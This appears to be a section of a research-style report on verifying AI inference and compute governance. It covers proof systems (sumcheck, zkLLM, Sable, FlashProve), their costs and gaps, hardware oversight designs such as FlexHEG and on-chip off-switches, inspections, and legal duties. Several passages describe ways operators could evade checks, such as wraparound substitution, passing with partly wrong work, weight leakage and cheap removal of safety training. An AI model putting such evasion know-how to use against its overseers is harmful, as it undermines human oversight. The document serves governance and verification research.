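Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. The *sumcheck* protocol checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round, the operator sends a short polynomial that summarises the remaining terms, and the overseer replies with a random number that halves the number of terms. Two different short polynomials agree at very few points, so a random number almost always exposes a false one. For other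 operations, the operator proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. A hash of the proof so far usually supplies the random numbers, so the overseer doesn't need to be online.

The arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number, like hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Two sums that differ by exactly that prime look equal, so an operator could substitute a wrong result and still pass the check. Solberg's system therefore also proves that every value is too small to wrap.

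Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The operator also has to commit to far more data than the model contains. Solberg counts about 600 billion values for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 16,384 tokens.

Even so, proving has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM. That estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove the whole text at once. The table uses figures from Xia and colleagues, Solberg, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each system ran on one GPU, but the GPUs and text lengths differed.

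| System | Model size | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB for 2,048 tokens |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Attestable (2026, vendor's claim) | 31 billion | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |

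FlashProve comes from Anthropic and several partners. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

Generating a proof with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary software. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, but Solberg's baseline is his own exact-arithmetic engine, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. He estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Gloria Z's June 2026 figure of "several orders of magnitude" is now too pessimistic for inference but still about right for training. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand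 times as long as the step itself.

Few companies would pay 70 times as much for every answer, but an auditor could check a sample, as with log receipts. The operator would commit to all its answers, and the auditor would then demand proofs for 300 chosen at random. If 1% of the answers were bad, the auditor would have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take about 47 minutes to prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens.

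### What the proofs leave open

The proofs cover a version of the model that uses exact, whole-number arithmetic. Most services use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change slightly with the order of the calculations, so the operator has to serve the exact version or accept mismatches. Solberg compared the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on a test text and found that they had the same most likely next token (roughly, the next word) at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the exact version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original in tests of knowledge and mathematics, so many of the differences may not matter much to users.

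Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that an honest company can fail to produce a proof if its real service gives a different answer from the exact version. Song instead leaves the service unchanged and checks random pieces of its actual calculation, allowing for rounding. If half the work in an answer is bad, each random check has a 1/2 chance of missing it, so 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. An operator who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting a bad answer past the checks.

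But with that setting, an operator can do just under half the work wrongly and always pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 691 checks instead of 105 in each of three groups, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time, so it is too early to say whether the method suits large services.

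*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along a path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The faster protocol gives the overseer weaker evidence because most of the calculation goes unchecked. Each proof also discloses some of the weights.

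Sable isn't suitable for secret weights either. Solberg calculates that the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens and doesn't support random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Solberg notes that each FlashProve proof checks only one output token by default. An optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard.

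The checking software must also be correct. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to verify FlashProve's protocol. However, according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reported no plans to use the system at Anthropic or elsewhere.

In the running case, a proof would expose an operator who swapped the model or retrained it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which retraining on ten examples removed a model's safety training for under $0.20. A proof of the main model doesn't cover the filter, so the developer would need to publish a separate commitment for the filter's model and prove its scores too. A proof also doesn't hide the user's prompt from the operator, or reveal an unfiltered copy whose answers nobody submits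 for proof. The operator can still ignore the stop message.

### Hardware built for oversight

Existing AI chips weren't designed to constrain their owners, but future ones could be. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. Both sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secrets and may permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses. The second processor could count operations, record which data a training run used, or enforce a licence.

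*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with a design that scatters thousands of small off-switches across the chip. Each switch controls a necessary piece of circuitry and needs regular permission to keep it running. With 10,000 switches of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an NVIDIA H100. According to the paper, 40,000 would probably not be enough once the designers added protection against attacks that measure power use or manipulate voltage. Scattered switches are hard to disable all at once, but they have no sealed enclosure. FlexHEG's single processor is easier to seal, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole mechanism, and nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip.

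The paper classes both designs as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of at least five and a half years. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

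The root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the first software to run, is further along. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for it that anyone can inspect for back doors, and FlexHEG's designers recommend using one for the second processor. Gloria Z notes that some open chip designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. However, the rest of an AI chip remains closed, and even with an open design, an inspector can't easily tell whether the factory followed it.

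Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips to compare them with the design. The vendor's control of the keys is a separate problem. Gloria Z suggests *physically unclonable functions*, which derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental manufacturing variations, so the vendor doesn't have to generate a key and put it on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that this method needs more research on security and feasibility.

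Purpose-built hardware also shifts power to whoever issues the licences. A country that imports such chips would give the issuer a way to switch off the country's data centres. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce this danger, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Inspection and legal duties

Physical inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable now. Inspection depends on site access and honest inspectors, not on the operator's software, but occasional visits leave gaps. The paper describes a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive hardware testing and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say this level isn't yet feasible.

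*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a workshop it co-hosted, concludes that reports generated by trusted hardware inside a hostile state's data centre are probably insufficient on their own. It says measurements from outside should be harder to manipulate in some ways. Their coarseness can be an advantage, because operators are more likely to accept a sensor that can't reveal their commercial secrets.

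Legal duties influence the people who give the orders. Gomes lists several that could apply to AI: product liability for companies that deploy modified models, liability for platforms that host systems without attestation, and penalties for suppliers who help evade export controls. Unlike filters, these duties give companies a financial reason to comply. They have little effect on people who misuse a model and have no business to lose, and none on a government that exempts its own agencies.

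Enforcing a legal duty also requires evidence that somebody broke it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the UK and the US (under an order revoked in January 2025) all relied on companies to report their own computing figures, with no independent technical check. In the running case, the contract could make the cloud provider pay heavily for changing the filter's threshold, but the developer would still have to discover the change. The gateway's log and a sample of cryptographic proofs would be useful in court because the provider can't rewrite them.

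### Will commercial demand pay for treaty-grade hardware?

Gloria Z is optimistic that ordinary business will produce much of what auditors need, because they could reuse checks that companies already maintain for their private AI services. That would be much easier than persuading companies to install something unprofitable. She also points out that security components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as the Linux kernel and standard encryption methods did, and hardware might too.

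AI developers have their own reasons to want this technology. Anthropic gives two reasons for confidential inference: to protect its model weights from increasingly capable attackers and to prove that users' data stays private. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that proof of which model is running would help developers catch insiders who tamper with it.

The objection is that these customers want protection from others, while a treaty needs hardware that resists tampering by its own owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100's protections were meant for cloud customers sharing machines and don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Even Gloria Z accepts that companies gain little from going beyond those protections.

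One kind of commercial customer, a developer that installs its model on a client's premises, does need hardware that resists its owner. If the weights are valuable enough, the developer might pay for sealed enclosures and protection against interposers, which treaty inspectors could also use. The developer has much less reason to pay for a count of every chip in the building or a root of trust that rival governments would both accept. Commercial demand will therefore probably improve the software and may improve the enclosures, but governments will have to fund the rest.

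Governments may not have long to require special chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies, and estimates of how long that will take range from years to decades.
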